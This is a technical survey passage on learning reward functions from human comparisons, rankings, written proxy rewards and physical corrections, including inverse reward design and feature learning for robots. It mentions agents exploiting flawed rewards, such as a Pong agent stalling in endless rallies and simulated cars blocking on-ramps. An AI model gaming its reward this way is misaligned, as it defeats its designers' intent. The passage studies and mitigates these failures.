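The robotics tasks are weaker evidence against rewards built from given features. Christiano and colleagues remark that the true rewards there are second-degree polynomials of the network's inputs, and that a simpler method would have been enough for those tasks alone. The true reward can be written as a weighted sum of the inputs, their squares and their products, but not of the inputs alone. For example, contractors judging a robot arm reaching towards a target were told to prefer a clip where it stayed at an intermediate distance throughout to one where it was near for half the clip and far for the other half.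 If the distances are 1 and 1 in the first clip and 0 and 2 in the second, a reward of minus the distance gives both clips −2. Minus the squared distance gives −2 and −4, so it favours the first clip, as the instruction requires.

### A reward that stops being right

The policy changes during training, so it reaches situations that no earlier comparison covered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward network learned only part of the reward, and the policy exploited what was missing. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. To solve this, they collected comparisons of the policy's current behaviour throughout training.

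In the robotics tasks, comparing single frames instead of longer clips would also have required many more answers to get the same results. People need a moment to understand even a very short clip, and after that the time they take grows roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which the time grew in this way.

They also tested whether comparisons were a good substitute for scores by training the network on the exact total reward of each clip instead. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better than even these exact scores, probably because rewards vary so much in size that they are hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, neither was consistently better.

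### Ranking imperfect demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, collect all the preferences before training, so no one has to be available to answer questions throughout it. Their method, T-REX, takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a reward network on pairs of them with the Bradley–Terry loss. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the trained network as its reward.

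A ranking of demonstrations can help a learner do better than any of the demonstrators. If three drivers complete a course at average speeds of 40, 60 and 80 km/h, and a judge ranks the faster drivers higher, a method that imitates all three will average about 60, and one that imitates the best will reach only 80. A reward that increases with speed fits the ranking and is higher still at 100. On two simulated running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations, performed significantly better than its demonstrations in every set tested.

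The ranking doesn't determine how far the learner should extrapolate, though, because a judge who thinks 90 km/h is ideal would rank the three drivers the same way. The learner has to rely on the form of the reward function to extrapolate, and T-REX produces only one reward, without indicating how many others would fit the same ranking.

### Learned features under a linear last layer

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, set out to measure how uncertain such a reward is. Their method, Bayesian REX, produces a large sample of rewards that fit the ranking. To make this practical, they returned to writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, but used features that a neural network had learned.

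The network first learns to turn each Atari screen into 64 numbers. It trains on the ranking and on four tasks that need no human labels:

- infer which action was taken between two successive screens
- predict the next screen from the current one and the action
- estimate how far apart in time two screens from a demonstration are
- reconstruct a screen from its 64 numbers

Each task leads the network to keep different information. For example, inferring the action may require tracking only the player's movement, while estimating elapsed time requires representing longer-term progress. Brown and colleagues then freeze these layers, so the 64 numbers become φ(s), and the reward is w·φ(s) with 64 unknown weights. The designer no longer supplies the features, but the method keeps the weighted sum and the assumption that reward adds up over time.

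The program samples the posterior over w with a random walk. At each step, it makes a small random change to the current weights, rescales the result to length 1, and computes the probability of the ranking under the new weights. If the ranking is at least as probable as it was under the current weights, the program accepts the new ones. Otherwise, it accepts them with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one. Over many steps, the walk visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

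This takes little computation because the reward of a demonstration is again w·φ(ξ), and the feature totals φ(ξ) don't change once the features are frozen, so the program computes them once and stores them. Suppose there are 12 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, and the walk takes 100,000 steps. If every layer of the network could change, each step of the walk would require 12,000 passes through the network, or 1.2 billion in total. With frozen features, the program makes only 12,000 passes in total, and each step of the walk then takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications.

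Comparisons also make it possible to evaluate a candidate reward without planning. Ramachandran and Amir's method requires computing the optimal behaviour for each candidate, whereas the Bradley–Terry model only requires adding up the rewards of existing trajectories. Brown and colleagues report that Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. A single sample with the older method would have taken more than ten hours of reinforcement learning on a powerful graphics processor.

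Demonstrations are sometimes better evidence than comparisons. On small grids where both methods were practical, the older method did significantly better when both had more than five optimal demonstrations and Bayesian REX could only compare them with random behaviour. With at least ten ranked but imperfect demonstrations, Bayesian REX did about as well as the older method did with the same number of optimal ones.

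For Atari, Brown and colleagues used 12 imperfect demonstrations, which make 66 pairs, and ranked them by their true scores. The average scores were:

| Game | Best demonstration | GAIL | T-REX | Bayesian REX, average reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 355.5 | 3,335.7 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 |
| Breakout | 32 | 0.28 | 221.3 | 390.7 | 393.1 |
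| Enduro | 84 | 0.28 | 586.8 | 487.7 | 135.0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0.0 | 747.3 | 734.7 | 606.0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 370.2 | 1,032.5 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 |

Both ranking methods beat the best demonstration in every game. Using a weighted sum of learned features does not seem to lower scores much here, since Bayesian REX beats T-REX in three of the five games. The last two columns also support Ramachandran and Amir's preference for the average reward. The most probable reward does slightly better in two games but scores less than a third as much in Enduro. The rankings contained no human errors, so these results don't show how well either method handles mistaken rankings.

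### Which uncertainty the samples contain

Brown and colleagues evaluate a policy under each of 100,000 sampled rewards. Because the reward is linear, this requires only one estimate of the policy's feature expectations μ, followed by a product w·μ for each sampled weight vector w. They use the average of these values to predict the policy's performance and the fifth percentile as a cautious lower bound.

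They tested this on policies of different quality, including one that never acted. In Beam Rider, an agent can survive without acting until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps. This idle policy scores nothing in the real game, but its average predicted reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best ordinary policy in the test, because a reward of about 0.001 per step added up over the long game. Its lower bound was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the ordinary policy. Some of the sampled rewards gave idleness a slightly negative value, and the differences between samples grew with the length of the game. Choosing between the two policies by lower bound would therefore have avoided the idle one, despite its higher average.

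The lower bound was less reliable in Breakout. The idle policy had a bound of 1.0, higher than the 0.5 of a weak policy that at least scored some points. The policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 in this test but had a bound of −370. Brown and colleagues think this was because no demonstration had scored more than 32, so the ranking contained no evidence about play at that level. After they added one game by this policy and one by the idle policy to the ranking, the two bounds changed to 289 and −13.5. A low bound can therefore mean that a policy is bad or just that it is unlike the demonstrations, and a person may have to look at the policy to find out which.

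The sampled rewards all use the same frozen features and differ only in their 64 weights, so they can't show uncertainty about anything those features leave out. If the network gives a wet road and a dry road the same 64 numbers, all 100,000 rewards give them the same value. The learner can then assign a high probability to driving fast being good, even though this is wrong when it rains. The opposite problem, a form of causal confusion, arises when a feature merely accompanies good play. The samples can differ in the weight they give that feature, but only if the ranking leaves the weight uncertain.

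Training the network again from a different starting point could produce different features and a different posterior, and the lower bound doesn't include this variation either. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the preferences are accurate and the random walk has explored the weights properly. They leave detecting when a relevant feature is missing to future work.

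## Inverse reward design: a written reward as evidence, from 2017

A ranking of recorded games contains no evidence about situations that didn't come up in those games. A reward written by hand has the same gap. Its designer tests it in a few environments and adjusts it until the robot behaves well there, but can't check what it rewards everywhere else.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward that works well on test maps of grass and dirt. Later the robot comes to lava, which she had not considered. Her reward still gives lava some value, perhaps zero, so a robot that maximises the reward as written may drive into it.

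Inverse reward design (IRD) treats Alice's written reward, the proxy, as evidence about the reward she meant, but only about what mattered on her test maps. A reward that punishes lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot should consider it as likely as the one she wrote.

### How likely a designer is to write a given reward

IRD treats the writing of a proxy as a Boltzmann-rational choice, with each proxy valued by the true reward of the behaviour it causes in training. Let w̃ be the proxy's weights, w* the true weights, and φ̃ the expected feature totals of a robot that follows the proxy in training. Then

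P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃)

Here β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Because the true reward is a weighted sum, w* factors out of the expectation, as it did for Abbeel and Ng. The proxy's weights matter only through φ̃, so two proxies that cause the same behaviour provide the same evidence.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some weights w are the true ones:

P(w | w̃) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃) ÷ Z̃(w) × P(w)

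where P(w) is the prior and Z̃(w) adds up exp(β · w·φ) over every proxy that Alice might have written, with φ the feature totals each would produce.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target. The long one crosses 8 dirt cells, and the short one crosses 2 dirt cells and 3 grass cells. Alice writes a reward that sends the robot the long way. Let β = 5, and suppose that half of the rewards she might have written lead to the long route and half to the short one. Four candidates for the true reward start out equally likely.

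| Weights on dirt, grass, lava | True reward of long route | True reward of short route | Chance that Alice's proxy leads to the long route | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, −0.5, −10 | −0.8 | −1.7 | 98.9% | 42.2% |
| −0.1, −0.5, +10 | −0.8 | −1.7 | 98.9% | 42.2% |
| −0.1, −0.1, −10 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| −0.1, −0.1, +10 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 18.2% | 7.8% |

The probability that grass is worse than dirt rises from 50% to 84%. The probability that lava is terrible stays at 50%. Neither route contains lava, so its weight is always multiplied by zero, both in the numerator and in Z̃. The lava weight therefore drops out of the likelihood, and its posterior equals its prior, whatever weight Alice happened to write for it. (If the prior ties the lava weight to the others, learning about grass can still shift it.)

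### A constant that needs a plan for every reward

Without Z̃, the inference would favour rewards that assign high values to everything. In this example, adding 100 to a candidate's reward for reaching the target multiplies the numerator by exp(500), although the candidate explains Alice's preference for the long route no better than before. The addition multiplies Z̃ by the same factor, so dividing by Z̃ cancels the increase.

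Computing Z̃ exactly is usually infeasible. It requires solving a planning problem for each possible proxy to find how a robot would behave under it, and there are infinitely many proxies if the weights are continuous. Z̃ also depends on w, so unlike an ordinary normalising constant, it doesn't cancel in a comparison of two candidates.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The simpler one draws a finite sample of proxies, plans for each, and sums exp(β · w·φᵢ) over the sample. They found that including the candidate w itself in the sum helped. Their printed formula adds that term as w·φ_w, without the exponential that the other terms have. This is presumably a misprint for exp(β · w·φ_w), because the term could otherwise be negative.

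The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, raised to the power β. This gives the posterior of maximum entropy IRL. In effect, the program plans once with the proxy, records the feature totals φ̃, and runs IRL as if Alice had given β demonstrations with those totals. A better designer has a higher β, so her proxy counts as more demonstrations.

### Planning for the worst sampled reward

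Planning with the average of the posterior does not make a robot cautious. In the example, lava's average weight is 0, which is better than dirt's −0.1, so the robot would take a detour to drive over lava.

An experiment in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same effect with demonstrations instead of a written reward. One cell of a small grid has an unknown reward, and crossing it is the quickest way to the goal. Under the average reward, crossing the cell has a value of 8.0 and turning away has a value of 5.2, so the learner crosses. When the learner instead plans with the average minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the learner goes around the cell.

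Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weight vectors from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across them. One sample with a lava weight of −10 is enough to keep the robot out of the lava if it has another reasonable route.

"Inverse Reward Design" compares two ways of finding the worst case across sampled reward functions: once for the whole trajectory, or separately at each step. Suppose lava and mud are both new, one sample gives lava −10 and mud +10, and another gives lava +10 and mud −10. A path over one cell of each totals 0 under both samples, so the whole-trajectory worst case is 0. Step by step, the worst case is −10 for each cell, or −20 in total. The step-by-step version was much more reliable in the paper's tests. The paper suggests this is because each new terrain needs a low reward in only one sample, which can differ between terrains,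 whereas the whole-trajectory version needs a single sample that gives all of them low rewards.

The two versions also break different assumptions. The worst case for a whole trajectory is generally not a sum of rewards for single states, so ordinary planning methods don't apply. The step-by-step version is such a sum, but the reward at each step is the minimum of several weighted sums, which is not itself a weighted sum. A robot that assumes the true reward is linear but is uncertain about the weights therefore plans with a nonlinear reward.

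Worst-case planning depends on where the features' zero point is set. Suppose action A beats action B by 4 under one sampled reward and loses by 1 under another. If B's features are all zero, A's worst case is −1 and B's is 0, so the robot picks B. If A's features are all zero, B's worst case is −4 and A's is 0, so the robot picks A. Shifting every feature by a constant changes neither the posterior nor the best plan under any single reward, but it reverses the decision here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the average features from the training environment worked best. With this choice, a robot that is uncertain about the reward falls back on behaviour like that in training.

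### Four versions of Lavaland

They tested IRD on simulated maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass in training, and 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass in the test. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava and compared IRD with a robot that took the proxy literally. They plotted the rates for four conditions, which come to this:

| Condition | What the reward uses | What goes wrong in the test | Result |
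|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator per terrain, including lava | Lava appears for the first time | IRD avoids lava that the literal robot may cross |
| Reward hacking | Three terrain indicators from each of two sensors | The sensors disagree about lava | IRD enters the deceptive cells less often |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no indicator for lava | Lava produces a new pattern of numbers | Much like the first two |
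| Classifier outputs | A classifier's label for each cell: dirt, grass or target | The classifier has no label for lava | Much harder for every method |

In the reward hacking condition, both sensors identify every cell correctly during training, so only the sum of their weights affects behaviour. If the target is worth +1 and grass −0.2, those values could come entirely from the first sensor's weights, entirely from the second's, or from any mixture of the two. In the test, one sensor identifies a lava cell as grass and the other identifies it as the target. The lava cell is worth +1 under some of these rewards and −0.2 under others, while a cell that both sensors identify as the target is worth +1 under all of them, so an agent that plans for the worst case heads for the real target.

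The other two conditions are more realistic because the robot has no feature for lava. Each terrain produces 50 numbers from its own bell-shaped distribution. For the raw-observation condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, which they had scored +0.1, −0.2 and +1. These examples mostly constrain the value of the three typical patterns, so many combinations of the 50 weights fit them. Some of those combinations penalize the pattern that lava produces, so a cautious robot avoids lava.

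The literal robot did worse with classifier outputs because the classifier has to give each lava cell one of the three familiar labels. If it picked labels at random and the map had five lava cells, there would be an 87% chance that at least one was labelled as the target. IRD also did worse. The proxy's behaviour now depends on the labels, which are a nonlinear function of the 50 numbers, but IRD still models the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. It has to find weights that roughly reproduce the behaviour as well as work out how uncertain they are. Finding suitable weights is much easier when the proxy is itself a weighted sum of the raw numbers.

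These tests favoured caution. The only new terrain was lava, so avoiding anything new was always right, and a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The researchers drew the rewards at random for the first two conditions and fixed them in advance for the others, rather than having people write them.

### Doubt in the wrong place

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the restriction to linear rewards a key limitation and say IRD can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. Their example is a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values.

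This can fail badly with the colours on their own map. Grass is green, lava is red and the target is yellow, which on a screen is red plus green. If the colours are pure and the reward is a weighted sum with no constant term, the target's value must equal lava's value plus grass's. If the target is worth +1 and grass −0.2, lava has to be worth +1.2. Every reward that fits the training map then gives lava a higher value than the target, so planning for the worst of them doesn't help.

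Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, suggest that a car whose reward was written for clear weather could use IRD to slow down on wet roads. Whether it would depends on the features. If they include the product fast × wet, that feature is always zero in dry training, so the prior over its weight stays unchanged and worst-case planning slows the car down. If they include only "fast" and "wet", the only uncertainty is about the weight on "wet", which can't affect the choice of speed. Driving fast then scores highest under every sampled reward, so the car doesn't slow down in the rain.

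Even with good features, a cautious robot avoids welcome surprises, such as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a giant pot of gold, along with bad ones. They expect that asking the designer further questions will be the key to correcting mistaken rewards.

### Questions about second-best behaviour

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turned those questions into a method. In its example, Alice is programming an assistant to buy flights. She likes low prices but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). She first gives price a weight of −1, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. When she adds −5 for each stop, it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. Given a different set of flights, the assistant buys a cheap red-eye, because she forgot to include red-eyes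 in the reward.

IRD alone can infer from Alice's final reward only that the $7 flight was the best one available, which would be true whether or not she minded red-eyes. Active IRD therefore has Alice choose between two rewards that both ignore stops. One would lead to buying an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 red-eye. She picks the first, so if the flights are otherwise alike, she must be willing to pay more than $2 to avoid flying overnight.

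The question is useful because neither of these flights is the one she really wants. A designer who never errs and picks the best of ten rewards gives one of ten possible answers, or 3.3 bits of information. Comparing the rewards in pairs can reveal their complete order, which has 3,628,800 possibilities, or 21.8 bits. Small questions also need less computation, because the normalising constant sums two or five terms instead of one for every reward she might have written.

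In a "feature query", the program instead fixes most of the weights and asks Alice to set one or a few others, for instance with a slider, while she watches how the behaviour changes. The program chooses each query to maximise the expected information gain.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features and on a 10 by 10 grid with 20 objects, some for the robot to approach and others to avoid. They measured test regret, the true reward lost in new environments by planning with the average inferred reward. Choosing from a large set worked better for the first question, but after as few as five questions, small randomly chosen sets produced lower regret than ordinary IRD. Questions that the program selected did better still.

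### Linear questions and a quadratic reward

In the most relevant experiment, the true reward was quadratic, with hundreds of interaction terms. The program's queries still covered only linear rewards, which are easier for a designer to understand.

This can work because the learner uses each linear reward only to generate behaviour. If Alice chooses the reward that leads to flight A over the one that leads to flight B, she reveals that A is better under her true reward, whatever form that reward has. The learner can then check each quadratic candidate against her answer. Feature queries used this way led to low test regret and did better than random queries or repeated ordinary IRD.

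The researchers also ran the inference under the false assumption that the true reward was linear. The learner's posterior had low entropy, which indicates confidence, but its test regret was high.

The driver in the running example shows how this can happen. If half the days are wet, a learner without the product feature settles on a weight of −0.54 for "fast". After 100 days its posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.2, and after 10,000 days about 0.02. The extra data makes it more and more certain of a value that is wrong in both kinds of weather. As with Bayesian REX, a narrow posterior can't tell a designer whether the features were adequate. (Detecting this takes a separate test of how well any candidate explains the person's choices.)

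"Nonlinear" has a limited meaning in this experiment, though. Mindermann and colleagues note in an appendix that all their rewards, including the quadratic ones, are weighted sums of a shared set of features, which makes it possible to average them. Only the learner that succeeded had the squares and products among its features. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that a neural network could work the same way if all the candidate rewards shared every layer except the last. Bayesian REX later used that design for rankings.

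The designers were also simulated. A program answered each question using the model of choice that the learner assumed, with the same β, and in the main experiments the true reward was always one of a million candidates that the learner considered. Real designers may err in ways this model doesn't predict. The method also doesn't solve the lava problem, because questions about behaviour in an environment without lava can't reveal the true reward for lava.

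### One reward for each environment

Ratner and colleagues used the same inference to make reward design easier. A designer usually has to find a single reward that works in all the training environments, and a change that fixes the robot's behavior in one often spoils it in another. In their method, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment. The method treats these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward and multiplies the probabilities to get a posterior. The robot then plans with the average reward under that posterior.

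Suppose a robot arm has to keep its distance from people, vases and the table. In a room with no people, the arm behaves well if the weight on the vase is 2 to 4 times the weight on the table. In a room with no vase, it behaves well if the weight on a person's head is 6 to 10 times the weight on the table. Together, these ranges imply that the head should count 1.5 to 5 times as much as the vase, although the designer never saw both in one room. This calculation assumes that the reward is a weighted sum. If a vase matters more when somebody is standing beside it, trade-offs learned in separate rooms can't be combined this way.

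Unlike the earlier IRD experiments, this one involved people. Thirty participants used sliders to set weights for a grid world with five training environments, and 60 did the same for a simulated robot arm with four features. Averaged over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than writing one joint reward and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also found writing separate rewards much easier.

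Part of this advantage might have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting up the work. To check, the researchers also applied IRD to the joint rewards. This improved the joint rewards in the grid world, but separate rewards still had significantly lower regret in both studies.

In follow-up studies in the grid world, splitting helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With two, the trade-offs were easy with or without splitting, and with all five, each environment was about as hard as the whole problem. Splitting saved a significant amount of time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

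The researchers showed participants ideal trajectories and asked for weights that would reproduce them, so participants didn't have to decide what they wanted. The trajectories came from a hidden reward built on the same features whose weights the participants were adjusting. The studies therefore measure how well people can tune a linear reward when a correct one exists.

### Looking for environments where the reward fails

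In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study very capable agents that pursue a reward fixed before they learn about their environment. They prove that, under certain conditions, such a reward is safe only if it contains a prohibitive amount of information about what the designer wants. As possible solutions, they suggest asking the designer questions and continually updating the reward.

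Their main theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one gives no information about another. This resembles giving every state its own indicator feature, so the theorem doesn't cover a reward that is a weighted sum of a few features. How much a designer has to specify therefore depends heavily on how far the true reward generalises across situations.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had already built a method around repeated revision. After the designer writes a reward, their program uses IRD to infer which true rewards are plausible, then searches a large collection of environments for the one that would best distinguish between them. The designer revises the reward for that environment, and the process repeats.

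They tested it on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane, with a reward built from six features. The most useful environments often did not look difficult. In one example, the car crashed on a road with only two other cars. In a study with 14 robotics experts, rewards designed with the program's suggestions caused fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than rewards designed using random environments or the most crowded ones.

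A designer who notices a missing feature partway through can add it. The program then recomputes the posterior from all the earlier rewards, with one more weight. In principle, the reward could also be a neural network that reads raw input, but He and Dragan's driving experiments used weighted sums.

Computation limits the method, because each round requires a plan for every sampled reward in every candidate environment. With 1,000 samples and 100 environments, that is 100,000 plans. He and Dragan regard running reinforcement learning inside this loop as intractable, and leave open how to combine the two efficiently. The method also can't propose an environment outside its collection, so if the simulator contains no lava, the designer will never be asked about it.

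### A neural correction to a written reward

IRD assumes that the proxy works well at least where its designer tested it. Often even this isn't true. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give the example of rewarding the average speed of traffic, which can lead cars to block the on-ramps of a highway. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts from the written reward and learns what to add to it:

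r(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where s′ is the next state and g is a neural network that starts at zero. This restricts nothing, since any true reward equals the proxy plus some correction. The hope is that the correction is simpler than the whole reward. If a designer writes "+1 for driving fast" after testing on dry roads, the correction for the driver in the running example is −6 for driving fast in the wet and zero in the other three situations. The network can learn this without anyone naming fast × wet as a feature.

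To find the errors, the program trains a policy on the current reward and collects a person's comparisons between that policy's behaviour and a safe reference policy's. It then fits g with the Bradley–Terry loss and two penalties. One penalty keeps g near zero on both trajectories when the proxy already ranks them correctly, and the other keeps g near zero on the preferred trajectory when the proxy ranks them wrongly. Suppose the proxy scores A at 5 and B at 3, but the person prefers B. Raising B or lowering A would both fix the ranking, and the second penalty favours lowering A.

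This suits rewards that score bad behaviour too highly, a fault that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues believe accounts for most known cases of reward hacking. The penalties fade during training in case a reward has other faults.

On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat both learning a reward from scratch and other ways of repairing the proxy, and needed substantially fewer comparisons to reach good performance. The theoretical guarantee is narrower than the experiments, covering a variant of the method in small discrete problems where the true reward of a trajectory is linear in known features. The preferences in the experiments came from a Bradley–Terry model, not from people.

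Repair also takes effect later than IRD. The network learns that lava is bad only after a policy has driven into it, at least in simulation, and somebody has compared the result with a safer path. An IRD robot with suitable features can avoid lava the first time, but it then avoids the gold as well.

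## Missing and mistaken features, from 2018

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a desk, and its owner wants it to stay away from her laptop. If the robot's only features are its speed and its height above the desk, no choice of weights on them can express that preference. A designer could add the distance to the laptop as a feature, but the next owner may care about the angle of the cup or the distance to her own body. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, argue that for most real tasks nobody can list every relevant feature in advance.

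A neural network that takes the positions of the joints and objects as input doesn't need a list of features, but it has to learn which quantities matter and how to combine them from the same few demonstrations. If the owner guides the cup around the laptop once, she may want to protect the laptop or keep the cup upright, or she may just like curved paths. Each explanation is a different reward that fits what she did. Ruling out the wrong ones takes many more demonstrations, and somebody has to give them by moving the arm.

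From 2018, some robotics researchers tried to keep the short list of features and repair it when it failed. To repair it, the robot first has to detect that a feature is missing.

### Learning the wrong thing from a push

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied a robot that learns from pushes. The arm follows a planned path, a person pushes it, and the program works out how the push would bend the rest of the path. The usual method then changes the weights by

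w_new = w + α(φ(pushed path) − φ(planned path))

where α sets the size of the step. (The paper works with costs, so it subtracts the difference.)

A robot that learns reward weights from a person's pushes learns the wrong reward if the reason for a push isn't among its features. For example, a person might push the robot's arm away from her body and also lower it slightly. If the robot has a feature for height but none for distance to people, it learns to move closer to the table. Keeping a probability distribution over the weights doesn't help, because the distribution only compares sets of weights with one another and doesn't test whether any of them explains the push well.

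The proposed test relies on effort. Someone who wanted a lower path would have pushed straight down. So the program finds u*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features as much as the actual push u did, and estimates

β̂ = k ÷ (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of separate forces that the person can apply, one per joint. This is the β of Boltzmann-rational choice, which measures how reliably someone picks the best option.

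In a simplified example, a person can push the arm only down or sideways, so k = 2, and height is the only feature. She pushes 3 units sideways and 1 unit down. The downward push alone would have changed the height just as much, so β̂ = 2 ÷ (2 × (10 − 1)) = 0.11. If she had pushed 1 unit down and only 0.2 sideways, β̂ would be 2 ÷ (2 × 0.04) = 25. In the first case, she was either very bad at asking for a lower path or wanted something else.

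To find out what value of β̂ is too low, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct one thing about a moving robot arm with a single push: its distance from the table, its distance from them, or the angle of the cup it held. They then computed β̂ for robots with and without the relevant feature. β̂ was significantly higher for robots with the feature, and close to zero for those without it. The pushes still changed the features that the robots without it did have, so the usual method would have learned from those pushes.

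The β̂ values for pushes about known features varied widely, since some people push more efficiently than others. The program therefore converts β̂ into a probability that the push was about a known feature, rather than applying a strict cutoff, and takes a smaller step when that probability is low.

In a user study, 12 participants corrected the height or angle of a cup, and in half the tasks the robot had no feature for what they were correcting. The new method had significantly lower regret than the usual one in those tasks, and there was no significant difference in the others. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push meant to correct the cup's angle leaves the cup at the wrong angle.

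### A low β for every set of weights

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to whole demonstrations. The program considers many combinations of weights and β and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each. If the most likely β is low for every set of weights, no reward the robot can represent explains the demonstration well.

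Since choices alone can't separate β from the size of the weights, the program considers only weight vectors of length 1.

The driver on the wet road chooses with β = 1. If the weights must have length 1, a learner whose only feature is "fast" can give it a weight of +1 or −1. A second learner also has the product fast × wet, so it can represent the true weights, 1 and −6, up to scale. Their length is √37, so scaling them down to length 1 raises β to about 6.1 to keep the driver's choice probabilities the same.

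| Learner's features | Share of wet days | Driver seems to | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" | 10% | Like speed | 0.66 |
| "Fast" | 32% | Choose at random | 0 |
| "Fast" | 50% | Dislike speed | 0.54 |
| "Fast" and fast × wet | Any of these | Like speed in the dry and hate it in the wet | 6.1 |

The fitted weight of −0.54 from the earlier examples appears here as a weight of −1 with a β of 0.54, which is suspiciously low for someone who almost never drives fast in the rain. (The first learner leaves out "wet" for a reason. The choice of speed can't change the weather, so a learner with that feature could put nearly all its weight there and explain the same behaviour with a high β.)

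Bobu and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm moving a cup from a shelf to a table. They gave the robot three features (efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop) and compared each demonstration with 1,500 sampled trajectories. When a computed demonstration stayed as close to the table as possible, the method gave a high probability to the correct weights and the highest available β. When a person demonstrated the same thing, it still identified the correct weights, but with a somewhat lower β. When a computed demonstration avoided the person's body, for which the robot had no feature, the method spread the probability almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

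Depending on the situation, the robot should next either stop and ask, or discard the input and continue. If the program averages over β, it discards such input automatically. At β = 0 all behaviour is equally likely under every reward, so the demonstration doesn't change the probabilities of the weights.

A low β doesn't prove that a feature is missing, though. Somebody who ignores the weather and only mildly dislikes speed would also go fast on 36.9% of days, and the first learner in the table can't distinguish this person from the driver. β can also be high when the list is incomplete. The test can't detect a missing lava feature if lava never appeared in training, because the person's behaviour can be explained well without it.

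The test also gets weaker as the rewards get more flexible. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a rich set of rewards may explain any one input fairly well, so a missing feature looks like slight carelessness by the person giving the input. Only a lot of varied input would then reveal that no single reward explains all of it. They tested the method only on motion planning with a few features, where this problem is mildest.

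### Teaching a feature by hand

A robot that detects a missing feature can ask for it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced FERL, a method in which the robot requests "feature traces" when β is below a threshold. To teach the robot about the laptop, the person places the gripper directly above the laptop, where the feature should be highest, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights, and never has to give the feature a numerical value.

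A small neural network then learns the feature from the order of the states. If s comes before s′ in a trace, the feature should be higher at s, and the loss for that pair is

−log [exp(φ(s)) ÷ (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))]

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with feature values in place of rewards, and it uses every pair of states in a trace. The traces in the 2022 experiments averaged 31 states, which makes 465 pairs, so ten such traces give 4,650. These pairs give the network much more to learn from than ten labels would, though they aren't independent, because the order of neighbouring states implies the order of all the others.

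If the network learned only from the order within each trace, it could assign one trace values from 9 down to 8 and another values from 1 down to 0, although both start above the laptop and end at a comfortable distance from it. A second loss therefore treats the starting points of any two traces as tied, and does the same for their end points. If the network assigns 2 to one start and 0 to another, the loss for the tie is 2.25, compared with 1.39 for equal values. When a feature is hard to demonstrate over its full range, the person can state the percentage of that range at which a trace starts or ends.

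The program adds the new feature to the list with a weight of zero, then updates that weight using the push that it couldn't explain. In the 2022 version, a person can also start with an empty list, teach the features one at a time, and then give a few demonstrations from which maximum entropy IRL learns the weights. The reward is again a weighted sum. Bobu and colleagues say it could be nonlinear in the learned features, but they want to keep the number of remaining parameters small.

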